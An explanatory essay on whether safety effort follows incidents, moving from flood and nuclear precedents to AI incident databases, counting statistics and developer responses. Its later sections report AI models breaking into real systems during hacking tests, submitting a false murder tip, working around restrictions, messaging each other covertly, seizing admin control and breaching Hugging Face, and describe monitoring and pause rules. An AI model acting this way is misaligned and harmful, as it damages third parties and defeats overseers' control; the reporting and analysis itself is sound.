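The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. When asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the group with the more famous names. In a separate test, listeners recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 very famous names, but only 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

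A flood that was on the news last month is easy to recall, which can make floods seem more likely than they are. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which people made a similar error about causes of death. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about 16 times as many.

Availability helps to explain why people buy insurance after a disaster, but when there has been no recent disaster, as is usual, people tend to neglect rare dangers. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a set of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half had to discover them by pressing two buttons as often as they liked and seeing what came up, before making one choice for real money.

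One of the gambles resembled the decision to buy insurance. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The risky option loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Of the 25 who pressed buttons, 12 had seen the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the risk. Six of the other 13 also took it.

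The students usually stopped after about 15 presses, which is too few to learn much about an event with a 10% chance. Real life can provide even less information. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 74% chance of going 30 years without a flood (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74), so most owners could reasonably conclude from their own experience that floods do not happen there.

Hertwig and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to what they had seen recently. Across the six gambles, the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. Some psychologists attribute the neglect of rare events entirely to small samples, but Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight such events more than sampling alone would explain. Either way, someone who relies on experience will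 usually take too little care during a long quiet period.

Near misses can weaken precautions further. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), participants who were told about earlier occasions when only luck had prevented a disaster were less likely to buy flood insurance than those who weren't. In a second experiment, participants given such information were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Specialists in risk and natural disasters reacted the same way, according to Newswise.

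How people interpret a near miss depends partly on whether it leaves visible damage. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people took fewer precautions after hearing of a harmless near miss, but not after hearing of one with obvious bad effects. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes near misses seen as disasters that did not happen from those seen as disasters that almost happened.

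These experiments used imagined storms, and the evidence from real life is less consistent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first missed South Carolina, but the study found no sign that people there took the warnings about the second less seriously. Organisations can also learn from near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports that airlines did so between 1990 and 2007, but only when the near miss belonged to a recognised category that had caused accidents before. Airlines may therefore overlook near misses that reveal a new kind of danger, from which they could learn most.

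### Public attention and policy windows

Governments face a similar problem because officials can deal with only a few issues at a time. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". A problem may exist for years while only specialists notice it. Then an event alarms the public, and people become confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. Their enthusiasm declines as they learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices, and their attention shifts to a newer problem. Downs noted that conditions are often worse before the alarm than at its height. He also thought that agencies and programmes founded during the alarm usually survive it.

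The political scientist John Kingdon explained why only some alarms lead to laws. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that major change requires a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. These windows close quickly, so the proposal usually has to exist beforehand. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989, for example, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in less than a year and a half, but its members had already been arguing over oil-spill bills for more than a decade.

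Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and widely noticed. He found that their effect depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use them. Engineers and earth scientists used earthquakes to press for research and safer buildings. For many years no comparable group did the same after hurricanes, and Congress responded mainly with disaster relief.

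These accounts suggest that safety effort only partly follows incidents. A disaster may determine when a law passes, but its contents may come from people who were studying the risk years earlier.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the problem and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. About 140,000 people left the area, although the radiation caused no measurable harm.

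A near miss had revealed the same weakness 18 months earlier. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut the cooling water. Their reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the core did not melt. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged colleagues to send operators new instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

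The accident prompted a response that the near miss had not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, imposed stricter requirements for operator training and emergency planning. By December 1979 the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects plants and compares their performance.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that campaigners used to argue for regulation, notes that safety rules were becoming stricter and utilities had cancelled many planned reactors before the accident. The accident reinforced both trends.

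The new safety system lasted partly because it did not depend on voters staying worried. Reactor operators fund the institute, and fees from licence holders cover most of the NRC's budget. Operators also have a permanent interest in one another's safety, since an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them.

Governments can loosen such rules decades later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor had announced plans to restart it to supply electricity to Microsoft.

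### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

Pandemic preparedness depends heavily on annual budgets. After the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million for emergency preparedness in 2002. By 2020 the annual amount had fallen to $675 million. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans, but by 2024 regular funding had risen only to $735 million, less than in 2002 even before adjusting for inflation.

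The Biden administration wanted to spend far more. It published a preparedness plan in September 2021 that would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, and asked Congress in March 2022 for $88.2 billion over five years, but Congress funded neither. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was obvious and the proposal was detailed, but political support was missing even while the pandemic was still going on.

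International funding also fell short. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pandemic preparedness required an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year to help poorer countries prepare, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, less than a tenth of one year's estimated need. The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026. The WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, 21% less than first proposed, although member states agreed to increase their compulsory contributions.

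Fading memory only partly explains the decline in pandemic precautions, which looks like the decline in flood insurance. Lockdowns and vaccines had also become partisan issues. When the Trump administration cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines in August 2025, its officials remembered the pandemic but rejected a particular response to it.

Successful precautions can also weaken support for future ones. In *Pandemic ethics*, Sandberg predicted in March 2020 that if distancing worked, people would underestimate how dangerous the virus had been and blame the government for overreacting. Sandberg gives the example of the Y2K bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates. Programmers did a lot of work to prevent failures in 2000, and many people now believe the problem was never serious.

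### Disasters and international agreements

Severe disasters only sometimes produce treaties. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in the Soviet Union in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt two conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping them respond. The fallout had crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the Soviet membership it needed to organise negotiations. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan.

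The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, followed the discovery of a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments had adopted the framework for that treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery. AI Impacts also lists the convention as a result of the discovery, but governments were acting on a scientific forecast. Having the convention in place made their response to the discovery much quicker.

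Disease outbreaks have led to slower and weaker agreements. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, governments strengthened existing international health rules. The 2014 Ebola epidemic produced many calls for reform but no new treaty. WHO members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted one in May 2025, without the United States. They gave the WHO no power to enforce it and postponed the rules on sharing virus samples and the vaccines developed from them.

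These cases are all famous, and people tend to remember the disasters that changed something, so the cases cannot show how often a disaster leads to an agreement. They do suggest that whether a disaster leads to an agreement depends less on the scale of the harm than on whether an institution and a proposal are ready.

### Rules that outlast attention

Distancing protects people only while they keep doing it, whereas a law remains in force until someone repeals it. In 1972 the American public learned that government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Two years later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which led to the ethics boards that still review federally funded research on people and protect participants who have never heard of the scandal.

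Lasting rules of this kind resemble the version of the epidemic model in which people respond to total deaths, and so stay careful after daily deaths decline. If disasters regularly lead to such rules, protective effort should increase in steps, and the comparison with distancing would apply to public attention but much less to safeguards.

But a law can remain in place and have little effect. Federal law requires many homeowners with mortgages in high-risk flood zones to have flood insurance. Gallagher notes that the authorities did not widely enforce this law and that about 97% of policyholders bought their insurance by choice. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, and by 2025 the Trump administration had left it almost without staff. Congress must also keep renewing the flood insurance programme, which dates from 1968. The programme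 lapsed for 43 days in late 2025, and Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* reports that the next extension, to September 2026, was the 34th short-term one since fiscal year 2017.

Some lasting rules have little to do with the events that prompted them. AI Impacts links Europe's decades-old restrictions on genetically modified crops to public alarm in the 1990s over mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved such crops.

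Precautions can also last longer when people do not have to keep choosing them. Homeowners have to choose flood insurance again every year, even when nobody is thinking about floods. Gallagher suggests selling policies that last several years or renew automatically, so that a decision made soon after a flood would still protect the household after the memory fades.

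## Why AI incidents are hard to count and what a rare one reveals

Gallagher could measure how people reacted to floods because the United States keeps good records of them. AI incidents have no comparable register. When an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, the event is usually counted only if a journalist reports it and someone adds the report to a collection. Any study of whether safety effort follows incidents therefore has to start from counts that partly reflect press coverage.

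### How three collections work

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive that opened in 2020, lets anyone submit a news report, and its editors decide what to accept. They group all reports of the same event as one incident and include near misses and allegations as well as proven harm. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, put the total at more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

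One incident number can cover a little harm or a lot. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the entries added between May and July 2026. Scammers reportedly sent two Florida households AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs, and each household's case has its own number. Discord, a chat service, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and all of those bans share one number.

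Globaia, which keeps its own smaller timeline, takes the database's annual totals from Stanford University's AI Index. They show fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. The previous edition of the index listed 233 for 2024.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead of submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. Language models sort them into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could have) and unrelated events. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges those it classifies as duplicates. But the software gathers articles about an event for only four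 days, so later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event. An accident could therefore be counted twice if it leads to a lawsuit months later.

By October 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards. The OECD's description of its methods gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another, or 3,650 and nearly 11,000 a year. The monitor can't have averaged 30 a day since the current method began in November 2024, because that would have added about 21,000 entries, more than its entire total. Even the lower rate gives a yearly count ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

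The third collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to label the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity. It adds no incidents of its own, so a rise in the tracker doesn't independently confirm a rise in the database. The labels are also uncertain. In MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers separately rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed at least as well with the reviewers' final joint ratings. Ten incidents is a small sample, but a chart of "severe" AI incidents probably depends a good deal on which person or model rated them.

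### What a rising total can mean

Recorded AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Each total is the product of how much people use AI, how often each use leads to harm, and what share of harmful events the editors find and accept. If use grew by 25% and that share grew by 24%, the total would rise by 55% (1.25 × 1.24 = 1.55) with no change in how often each use leads to harm.

A government deciding how much to spend on helping victims should still care about the total. The total is misleading only as evidence that the systems have become more dangerous.

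Changes in news coverage are harder to allow for. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, while newspapers also began to cover AI constantly. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but more stories about new products would lower that share even if they prevented no harm. Journalists' interests also change. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some gained coverage relative to the others while some declined or came and went. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that grab attention or touch on a current debate.

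The count also depends on what the editors choose to look for. Atherton's 2025 *AI Incident Roundup* begins at incident 1153, in August 2025, and the summer 2026 roundup ends at 1618, so the editors added 466 incidents in a year. They added 101 in the first three months, 108 in the next three (as Atherton recorded in February 2026), 109 in the three after that, and 148 in the last three. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. That search accounts for more than a third of the rise from 109 to 148.

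Most entries in a batch also describe older incidents. Of the first 122 entries in the summer 2026 list, only 41 are dated May, June or July of that year, and one dates from 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the totals for past years keep changing as editors add older incidents. The most recent year therefore tends to show fewer incidents at first than it will later, which could lead people to relax when nothing has improved.

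A change of definition or method can suddenly change the incident count. Before November 2024, the OECD used older machine-learning techniques to identify incidents. It is now relabelling the earlier entries with its new method, and until it finishes, a graph that spans that date will partly reflect the change in method.

Some harm never appears as an incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten cases and found that the hardest had no clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Perhaps no single conversation is serious enough to report. They suggest treating such harm as banks treat fraud, by accepting that some always occurs, measuring its rate, and raising the alarm when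 the rate changes abnormally.

### Driverless cars and the miles behind their crashes

Turning a count into a rate requires a measure of exposure. Driverless cars have an obvious one, the miles they drive.

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving their driverless cars, regardless of fault or press coverage. NHTSA does not collect mileage with these reports and warns against using the raw counts to compare companies. Separately, California requires companies that test driverless cars to report how far they drive, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its own mileage.

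A 2024 paper by Waymo's researchers covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver and found about 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities. That is about four crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 20. A later comparison over 56.7 million miles also found far fewer injuries. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the crash reports are public, so other researchers can check it.

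The AI Incident Database gives a very different impression of Waymo. Its summer 2026 list has at least six entries about the company, including a car that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and one that floodwater swept into a waterway in San Antonio. These reports can help engineers learn what can go wrong, but they can't show whether Waymo's cars are becoming safer, because the list doesn't include how many miles the cars drove without incident.

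Miles are an imperfect measure because a mile on a quiet suburban street is safer than one in a crowded city centre, so researchers have to compare similar roads. NHTSA estimates that people never tell the police about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that injure someone. A company that must report every minor crash would therefore look more dangerous than drivers who report few of theirs. In June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, so a fall in the count after that date may reflect the rule change rather than safer driving.

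It isn't clear what the equivalent of a mile is for language models. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which makes the rate four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

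Those two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, although they describe almost the same events. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably came from situations where a break-in was impossible, so including them makes the models look safer than they were. The number of incidents is also debatable. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that one of the four incidents was a set of attacks on the same company's website in four separate runs, so counting runs would give a total of at least seven.

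### A false tip that took 81 days to reach the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was in an automated test that had it generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. The model filled in the site's form as if it were a person who might know something about a killing.

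Anthropic discovered this after 72 days, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and nobody passed it to detectives.

Most of the delay came from ignorance rather than secrecy. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know anything was wrong until Anthropic contacted them, although the tip was in their own records. The people hit in a car crash usually report it, but here only Anthropic had the records that showed who or what had written the message.

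Even after a company finds an incident, outsiders may learn little about it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of misbehaviour on real websites but doesn't name the organisations affected. Anthropic says the organisations asked for this and that it protects their systems from attack. The reasons are sensible, but without names, editors of an incident database can't easily check a case or tell whether two reports describe the same one. The public knows that one case involved Philadelphia because the police issued a statement.

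If a company chose to hide an incident, there would be even less to count. Existing collections would struggle to detect it because companies test their models in private. Only 2% of the incidents classified in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* arose before a system's release.

Delays also make it harder to match reactions with incidents. The AI Incident Database dates an incident by when it happened, which for the Philadelphia tip was July. The OECD's monitor would pick it up from the news in October. A researcher who found no public reaction in July might conclude that people were indifferent, when nobody had heard of the incident yet. The October date is the right one for studying alarm, while the July date is right for estimating how often models misbehave.

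The lag can be even longer. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, after its first search had missed it. In the second search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. A company that doesn't look for incidents has none to disclose, so its record will seem cleaner than that of a competitor that spends heavily on monitoring. A journalist who ranks companies by their number of incidents may rank the careful ones as the most dangerous.

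During COVID-19, infections fell when people stayed at home. But when an AI company responds to an incident by monitoring its models more closely, the number of known incidents is likely to rise at first, just as more testing finds more cases of a disease.

### How much a small count varies by chance

Even a complete list of serious AI incidents would be short, and small counts vary a great deal by chance.

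If events happen independently at a steady average rate, the count in each period typically differs from the average by about the square root of the average. For an average of 10,000 disease cases a week, that is about 100 cases, or 1%. For an average of four AI incidents a year, it is about two, or 50%. A rise from 10,000 cases one week to 10,500 the next would therefore very probably reflect an increase in the underlying rate, while a rise from four incidents one year to six the next could easily be due to chance.

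The chance of seeing exactly k events in a year is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number per year, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is defined as 1). With an average of one incident a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1), or 37%. The table also shows what would happen if the danger doubled.

| Incidents in the year | Average of one a year | Average of two a year |
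|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two | 18% | 27% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% |

If AI incidents happen at a constant average of one a year, there is a 57% chance that at least one year in ten will have three or more. Newspapers would probably call that year a surge, and officials who responded to it would be reacting to chance. If the average then doubled to two, one year in seven would still have no incidents, and the same officials might conclude that their measures had worked.

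Waymo's four injury crashes are informative, though few, because we can compare them with the number human drivers would have had. If that number is 20, Waymo would still have had fewer with an error of two or even four either way. Without a similar benchmark, we can't tell whether four AI incidents are many or few.

Real events are rarely independent, which makes counts even less reliable. One guest can infect a whole wedding party, so case numbers vary by more than 1%. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same misconfigured internet connection, so they are closer to one warning than to four separate ones.

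### When a strong reaction to one incident makes sense

Single incidents deserve attention because, when there is little evidence, one event can be a large part of it.

The formula Gallagher used for floods also works for AI incidents. It adds the new events to the earlier ones and divides by the total number of years. Suppose experts start out as if they had seen one serious incident in ten years, so their estimate is 1/10, or 0.10 a year. If an incident happens the next year, they have two in 11 years, and the estimate rises to 2/11, or 0.18. If five quiet years follow, it falls to 2/16, or 0.125. The experts' concern nearly doubles after the incident and then fades, although they have made no mistake.

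The size of the jump depends on how much they knew beforehand. Someone who has seen ten incidents in a century of records also starts at 0.10, but their estimate barely rises.

| Earlier experience | Before the incident | Just after it | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident in 10 years | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.125 |
| Ten incidents in 100 years | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.104 |

The flood studies don't apply directly to AI because many towns had decades of flood records, and nobody has records that long for AI agents. A jump in concern that would be excessive after a flood could be reasonable after the first AI incident of its kind, so a jump followed by a slow decline does not prove that people are making an error.

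The estimate declines slowly. In the first row of the table, it is still 0.167 after one year without an incident, and it takes nine such years to return to 0.10. If a company doubled its safety staff after an incident and let the added staff go three months later, the absence of new incidents could not justify the decision, and the company would need another reason, such as having repaired the fault.

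Calendar years can mislead when use is growing, because a quiet year with many users is stronger evidence than one with few. Suppose the experts count units of use instead. They start with one incident in ten units and see another during the next unit, so their estimate rises to 2/11, or 0.18 per unit. Use then doubles each year, and three quiet years add 2, 4 and 8 units. The estimate falls to 2/25, or 0.08 per unit, which is below the 0.1 they started with. But the next year will have 16 units of use, so they should expect 16 × 0.08, or about 1.3 incidents. A serious incident is therefore more likely that year than in any earlier year, even though each use seems safer than it did at the start.

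### When the danger itself is changing

The formula assumes that the danger is the same in every year or unit of use. That is roughly true of a river, but it is a poor assumption for AI models, which companies replace every few months with more capable ones.

Suppose the true rate of serious incidents is 0.1 in the first year and doubles every year, to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8. The chance of getting through the first three years without an incident is e^(−0.7), or about 50%. Experts who started with an estimate of one incident in ten years and applied the rule correctly would lower it to 1/13, or 0.077, after those three quiet years, while the true rate rose to about ten times that in the fourth year.

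Giving more weight to recent years would help a little. Homeowners who discounted old floods were probably making an error, but discounting old evidence can be right for AI, because the good behaviour of a model that could not break into a company's network is weak evidence of how a model that can will behave. However, discarding the old years leaves even fewer events to learn from, so each new one will change the estimate more.

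Rates can also fall. Engineers may fix the cause of an incident within days, and the earlier failures then overstate the remaining danger. In either case, we can't detect the change from incident records until several more incidents have happened, or until fewer have happened than the old rate would predict. Capability tests and checks on safeguards can reveal a change sooner, although the link between test results and real harm is uncertain.

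### Whether small incidents predict large ones

Small incidents are more common than large ones, so they can seem useful as an early warning. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every serious workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many managers concluded that they could prevent disasters by reducing small accidents.

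The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery, which killed 15 workers, shows the weakness of that idea. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But slips on stairs have different causes from the overfilling of a tower with flammable liquid, so a drop in injuries did not mean that a tower was less likely to overfill.

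The stuck valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was a much better warning, because the same fault and the same operator error led to the accident at Three Mile Island. A small incident is good evidence about a large one if the same cause could produce both.

Most recorded AI incidents fail that test for the most extreme dangers. Of the 148 that the AI Incident Database added in summer 2026, Atherton classed 27 as scams and impersonation, 25 as political influence operations, and only 11 as AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. If those 11 had doubled, the total would have risen by just 7%, a change that a new police campaign against fraud could hide completely.

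A rare disaster can also matter more than all the common harms together. Suppose that each year AI systems contribute to 1,000 frauds costing $10,000 each, and that there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The frauds cost $10 million a year, and the disaster costs an average of $100 million a year. But there is a 90% chance that ten years of accurate records would not contain a disaster, and so would leave out most of the risk.

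Hoffmann found that the risk of harm so far was only weakly related to a model's capability, since many incidents involved simple systems built for one purpose. This is a good argument against regulating only the most powerful models. It is less reassuring about the future, because the data could not include harms that require abilities no model had yet.

Near misses can fill part of the gap if people judge them by what could have happened. Gomez and colleagues examined ten cases, including a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. They rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, and the harm possible if attackers had exploited the flaw at 4 to 5. A count of damage would give this case little weight, but an engineer would want to know how many other platforms had the same flaw.

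The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. Anthropic considers the behaviours in its October report much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. A model with the same tendency and control of a company's servers could do far more damage than one using a web form, so there may be a common cause, as there was with the valves. But nobody has shown that more capable models have this tendency to the same degree, and Anthropic says it is changing its training to reduce it.

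The incident is stronger evidence about monitoring. Everything the model did was in Anthropic's records, but the company took 72 days to notice. It would probably have taken longer if the model had been trying to hide what it had done.

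## How AI developers have responded to incidents

In July 2026, AI models escaped from a closed network where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This is the most informative case of how an AI developer responds to an incident, because OpenAI later published dated accounts of what its staff had known beforehand and what they changed. Competitors also had to decide whether to react to another company's failure.

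### From the breach to the admission

OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal network. Its staff began stopping the tests, and on July 20 they compared evidence with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21.

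OpenAI probably admitted the incident sooner because of Hugging Face's announcement. At first, nothing connected the July 19 alert to Hugging Face, but staff made the link partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, as the Philadelphia police missed the false tip, the public would have depended on OpenAI to discover and disclose what its models had done.

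The details came out over the next five weeks. OpenAI employees described the breach at a security conference on August 5, and the company published a technical report with a plan of action on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published a 91-page review the same day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In a summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", meaning an alarming event short of catastrophe that could prompt people to act against a larger danger.

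### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In mid-May, models in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. In late May, an internal team saw some of this and cases of models reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which models were again exchanging messages, and the on-call staff let the test continue.

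On July 4 the models' activity overloaded the service, and it stopped working. Investigators found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter access rules and reported a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day models had reached the internet again. The managers who handled the failure did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and writes in the summary published the same day that they "should have".

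These were the most useful kind of near miss, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, because the same behaviour later contributed to the disaster. But staff treated the July failure mainly as a software fault. OpenAI now acknowledges that misbehaviour by AI agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Airlines had similar difficulty with unfamiliar near misses.

OpenAI responded more strongly to another private warning. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before its admission, describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. The model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI paused access to the model, created new tests and added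 monitoring before restoring limited access.

OpenAI made these changes before it told the public about the escape, so publicity can't be the only thing that prompts a strong response. Whether staff recognise that a model has misbehaved may matter more. They recognised it in the GitHub case, but in early July they mostly saw a broken service.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first measures were shutdowns. It blocked the hacking test on July 20, and by July 23 its staff had reported stopping all work with the family of research models behind most of the breach. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It found one more version from the same family and shut it down on July 29.

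Other changes were meant to last. OpenAI put risky work in more isolated environments, with separate layers of protection so that one failure would not open a route to the internet. It also began writing clearer rules about who must respond when a model misbehaves and who can stop a test.

OpenAI also changed how it trains models. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that models discussed in their messages before and during the attack. OpenAI is therefore expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken. It is also teaching models to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them.

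Monitoring may be the most expensive lasting change. OpenAI already had software that checked models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write out while working) for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on the tests that led to the breach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI on August 18, requires monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

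OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would detect future incidents, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the breach to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and staff who received one on June 27 let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may be as important as the monitors.

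OpenAI says that many of its methods for training better-behaved models "were in development well before the incident" and that it is now applying them more broadly. The breach therefore seems to have sped up and broadened OpenAI's use of existing ideas more than it produced new ones.

### Separating the breach from the test results

OpenAI had a second reason to tighten security in August: its tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, already required safeguards during development for any model that reached a Critical threshold, even if the company had no plan to release it.

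The dates help to separate the two causes.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Documented trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July 20–25 | Blocked the hacking test and shut down the research models involved | The breach |
| August 7 | Announced a pause in work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Test results |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and announced wider monitoring | Both |
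| September 1 | Announced limits on access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | Mainly test results |
| Late September | Decided not to release the next Astra model | The model went beyond the scope of its tasks |

The July shutdowns were clearly a response to the breach, since OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until August 6. The tests prompted the August 7 measures. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that day's announcement, states that OpenAI was also starting to monitor every use of Astra as an agent.

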